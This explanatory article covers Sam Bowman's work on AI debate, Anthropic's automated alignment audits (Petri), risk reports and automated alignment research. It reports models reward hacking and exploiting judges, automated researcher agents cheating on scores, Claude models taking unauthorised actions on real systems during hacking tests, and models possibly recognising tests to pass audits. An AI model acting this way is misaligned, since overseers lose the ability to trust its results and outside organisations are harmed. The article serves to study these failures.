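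That experiment measured individual verdicts but didn't train a model on them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the ratings, and reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a model trained on mathematics problems with a weaker judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. The team then added a critic that received more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when it trained directly on the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability is valuable because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

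Debate can also help people who start out with false beliefs. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Much of the ten-point difference in final accuracy arose because people with mainstream views were talked out of correct answers in 22.9% of their consultancies, compared with 8.6% of their debates. Among skeptics, debate's advantage was under five points and not statistically significant.

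In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran several experiments with 507 people on obscure scientific and technological topics. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant improvement but still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy did not improve accuracy.

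The results for AI judges were less uniform than the title suggests. Without implanted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models showed no significant change, although several started above 84% and had little room to improve. In the slides for his 2023 talk, Bowman had suggested that model judges were probably a good proxy for humans during training, but these results suggest that this depends on the model.

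### Objections and Bowman's replies

After the talk, an audience member asked why debaters should have to defend claims they don't believe, when in peer review an author makes a claim in good faith and a reviewer looks for faults. Bowman replied that peer review works because people who argue for a claim usually believe it, which researchers shouldn't assume of a model. He compared debate to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. He did see room to give debaters more choice over what they defend. The critic in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues has that choice, because it can agree with the solution.

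Some answers may have no justification simple enough for a human to follow, for instance if a proof must cover an exponential number of cases. Bowman conceded that his protocol can't resolve such questions. The 2018 proposal was designed for them, but he thought it still had theoretical problems to solve. If these questions turn out to be central to safety, researchers will have to return to that approach.

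Another questioner worried that if both debaters lack the right theory, one may make a plausible but false argument that the other can't refute. Bowman answered that judges must not rely on the opponent to raise every objection, but must check for themselves that the evidence is genuine and the logic sound. A successful case would therefore often be close to a proof. He acknowledged that this would make debates long and expensive and that it wouldn't work for every question.

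Leaving uncertain debates undecided improves reliability, but it doesn't remove the mistakes judges make confidently. Bowman noted that in the NYU study with human debaters, judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6–7% of questions, despite months of practice. The judges in the study by Carro and colleagues had no such training, and only 75% of the judgments they made with at least 85% confidence were right.

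The most serious objection is that debate could train models to exploit human weaknesses. One debater always earns its reward by convincing the judge of something false, so it may learn to hide its errors where people fail to look. Bowman replied that he saw debate as a last resort for verifying safety or checking other methods, not a product for the public, so a small group of heavily trained judges might be enough. He also expected careful judges to stop falling for a fallacy once opponents had pointed it out often enough and the judges had lost a few times. If some flaws in human reasoning resist all training, he said, "none of this works". He suspected such flaws would also undermine science and democracy.

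Untrained judges do have weaknesses of this kind. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic such as jargon, fallacious reasoning or extra length. These tactics shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them, whether or not that side was right. But the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, and they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never adapted to the tactic. The experiment also doesn't test Bowman's claim that judges would learn to resist such tactics after repeated exposure and correction.

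Training can teach debaters to find these weaknesses on their own. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem because the AI judge favored length. The team stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for valid explanations. They think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge. However, their judge was not trained, whereas Bowman and Lanham's would keep learning alongside the debaters.

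## Alignment evaluation and automated research at Anthropic

Bowman's work at Anthropic included debate, and he later turned to testing new models for misalignment. He led NYU's Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024. While he still helped run that group, he wrote on his website that he also led a research division at Anthropic. In September 2024 he described himself as leading a technical safety research group there, and in April 2025 he was setting up a new team to test models for serious misalignment. In an undated profile, the research training program MATS describes him as leading a group on alignment and AI welfare, with a focus on evaluation. On a later version of his website, Bowman writes only that he works on technical AI safety.

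His new team was one of several at Anthropic working on alignment. Another, under Sam Marks, was trying to improve methods for auditing models. Others studied deliberately misaligned models or built safeguards around them.

### The Checklist and the bumpers

In *The Checklist* (2024), Bowman set out what Anthropic or a similar company would have to accomplish for the development of superhuman AI to go well. He described three periods. In the first, models can't yet replace people in every job that can be done remotely, and developers prepare for models that can. In the second, models reach that level and do much of the safety research themselves. By the third, models are broadly superhuman, and a developer that hasn't solved the main safety problems is unlikely to recover from a major error. Bowman listed no tasks for the third period because he hoped there would be none left.

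Scalable oversight belongs mainly to the first period. Bowman called it "the central pillar" of training the first human-level systems to do useful work reliably, especially on complex, open-ended tasks. This training would not have to be perfect, because developers wouldn't yet trust the systems with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch bad behavior before it led to a catastrophe. Bowman also wanted safeguards that would work even if a model was trying to cause harm, and outside organizations with enough public trust to judge a developer's evidence. He considered the lack of such organizations the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't address directly.

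His 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* is about what to do when training goes wrong. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman thought researchers were unlikely to understand alignment well enough, soon enough, to predict whether a given training run would succeed. He proposed relying on trial and error instead:

1. Start with a model that has learned from large amounts of text but has no training as an assistant.
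2. Train it to be helpful, honest and harmless, using human ratings, ratings from other models and current forms of scalable oversight.
3. Audit it at several points during this training, with many different methods.
4. If an audit finds a warning sign, look for the cause.
5. Go back to an earlier stage of training and try again.
6. Repeat until the warning signs stop, or change plans if the same failure keeps returning.
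7. Keep monitoring the model after release, and return to step 4 if necessary.

Alignment problems can have mundane causes. In a thread about the assessment of Claude Opus 4, Bowman described a problem that had persisted through fairly substantial safety training. A colleague had then noticed that the developers seemed to have left out a set of training data they had prepared in advance, which Bowman attributed partly to "a typo in a configuration file".

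The plan assumes that the loop will end after a reasonable number of attempts and that a model that passes the audits is very likely to be aligned. Each repetition weakens the second assumption, because developers who keep retraining until a model passes may end up with one that passes without being aligned. Bowman thought a full set of excellent tests might stay reliable through thousands of repetitions, but that with only two or three tests, even a handful of repetitions could lead to failure. He also expected both assumptions to start failing once models reasoned much better than people. Scalable oversight would then become a harder problem, and he hoped AI researchers would help solve it.

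Neither essay explains why Bowman's work moved from debate to evaluation. *The Checklist* doesn't mention debate, and *Putting up Bumpers* mentions it only in a footnote.

### How an automated audit works

An alignment assessment is a set of tests and investigations, carried out around a model's release, of whether it behaves as its developer intended. It looks for tendencies such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and willingness to help with harmful requests. Anthropic has used an automated tool called Petri in every such assessment since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool came out of the company's Fellows program and has been open source since October 2025. An audit with it has four stages:

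1. A researcher describes a situation to investigate in ordinary language. This description is the seed instruction. It might ask whether a model working as an accountant will hide its own mistake.
2. An auditor model plans an approach, plays the people in the scenario and invents the results of any tools the target model uses. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else.
3. A judge model scores the transcript on several kinds of bad behavior.
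4. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Petri can run many seed instructions in parallel, so researchers can try far more situations than they could act out themselves. The current version, *Inspect Petri*, includes more than 170 seed instructions. Meridian Labs develops it with the UK AI Security Institute.

The design can miss a problem if nobody writes a seed instruction for it, or if the judge gives a bad transcript a good score, because people are then unlikely to read it. This is the same supervision problem as in the debate experiments, with a model as the judge and people checking a small part of its work.

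The target may also recognize that the scenario is fake and behave better than it otherwise would. In January 2026, Anthropic released Petri 2.0, which added 70 new scenarios and measures to make scenarios more realistic. That month it also reported that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, though a model that hid its sabotage would be harder to catch.

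### Two assessments

In June and early July 2025, before Petri's release, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used its own tests, which covered sycophancy, self-preservation, help with misuse and other areas. They published their results on the same day in August.

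Techzine reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) that neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more often cooperated with misuse, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

How safe o4-mini appeared depended on the test. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) listed it among the models that resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But it was also more willing than some other models to help with misuse in simulated scenarios. A single safety score would have hidden this difference, since a model can resist jailbreaks and still comply with harmful requests made in other ways.

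The companies had also loosened some of the usual safeguards to see what the models were inclined to do, so the findings don't show how often users of the finished products would get such help.

In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic investigated a test in which Claude Mythos 5 caused harm outside a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute had given the model a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release. In nine of 43 runs (21%), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic examined one of these transcripts in depth and then the other eight, and the institute published an independent report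 alongside Anthropic's. Ordinary use would probably produce a much lower rate, since few users give a model a hacking task with its safeguards off.

Real incidents can be hard to interpret too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that believes such instructions may mistake a real server for part of the exercise, in which case its actions don't show whether it would knowingly break into a real one.

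Anthropic also missed one of the four incidents at first. It had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, which turned up three incidents, but the search left out some transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company found the fourth after coming across the omitted transcripts while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

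### Automating the research

In *The Checklist*, Bowman expected that AI systems would eventually do much of the work of aligning their successors. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an April 2026 study from Anthropic's Fellows program, tested whether Claude could already do some of it. The researchers chose weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model provides the training examples for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a future system that knows more than they do, much as in Bowman's artificial sandwiching.

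The aim is for the strong model to learn the task without also learning its teacher's mistakes. The study measured this as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's performance, S is the strong model's performance after learning from that teacher, and C is the strong model's performance after training on the correct answers. If W is 60%, S is 70% and C is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

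Two human researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each could run experiments, share findings on a forum and submit ideas to a server that returned a PGR score. They reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents somewhat, since they started from the humans' results and put in several times as many hours.

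The agents' best method also worked on tasks they hadn't seen, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but lowered coding performance. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The original experiments used two small open models, with 4 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, and the agents tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they were given.

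Some of the agents also cheated. On the mathematics tasks, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another agent, whose strong model was supposed to judge whether code was correct, ran the code against tests instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

The scoring server limits what the result means for oversight. The strong model learned only from its weak teacher, but the agents decided which ideas to pursue using PGR scores that the server calculated from the correct answers. People supervising a model that knows more than they do would have no such server. They could still reuse a method that agents had found on problems with known answers, but the failed trial with Sonnet 4 shows that a method may not carry over.

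In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) extended the approach in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents also tried to cheat 2.4% of the time, according to Four Signals' *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026). This is stronger evidence than the April study's that automated researchers are useful, because the agents worked on faults that developers want to remove. But each failure again came with a way to measure success.

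### Research that nobody can score

Anthropic suggested in the April study that agents might make up for poor research judgment by trying many ideas cheaply. That works when a score separates good ideas from bad ones, but otherwise someone has to judge which results to trust. Anthropic had deliberately picked a problem with a single objective score and acknowledged that most alignment problems are much less neat. It suggested that the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from coming up with ideas to checking experiments, and that people might eventually find agents' ideas much harder to verify. It hoped that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to evaluate less clear-cut work, such as planning a research project.

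People may do some of this checking badly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, is a co-author. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a test result reveals about behavior in situations too dangerous to test, or combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate of risk.

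Bowman's "bumpers" approach depends on several largely independent ways of catching a misaligned model. Evidence from different tests is hard to combine when they can fail for the same reason. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing each of three audits. If the audits are independent, it will pass all three one time in a thousand. If it passes each one by recognizing that it is being tested, it could pass all three nearly one time in ten. Bowman acknowledged that the bumpers could fail together and wanted researchers to build misaligned models to look for such failures.

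Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than those in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes no person would think to check for, and copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. In most sciences, later experiments would expose such errors, but in alignment research the first sign of one could be the release of a misaligned model. Bowkis and colleagues see two leading remedies, which are scalable oversight and training agents on tasks that people can check in the hope that the skill carries over. They doubt that existing forms of debate are enough, because debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

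### METR's review of the risk report

Anthropic already has to make such overall judgments in its risk reports. Bowman was the first author of the trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), written with Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky. They concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was low. In a talk about the report, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Bowman said the analysis had taken six months and information from hundreds of people.

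By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as a blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known faults would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It cited the alignment assessment as part of the evidence for the last claim. It listed as a limitation that models might recognize tests more often than the company believes.

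METR's best guess was again that the risk was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. If they are right, the main reason to think the risk is low will weaken as the models improve.

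Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. The arrangement still fell short of the independent judge Bowman had called for in 2024. Five days before the review was published, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions.
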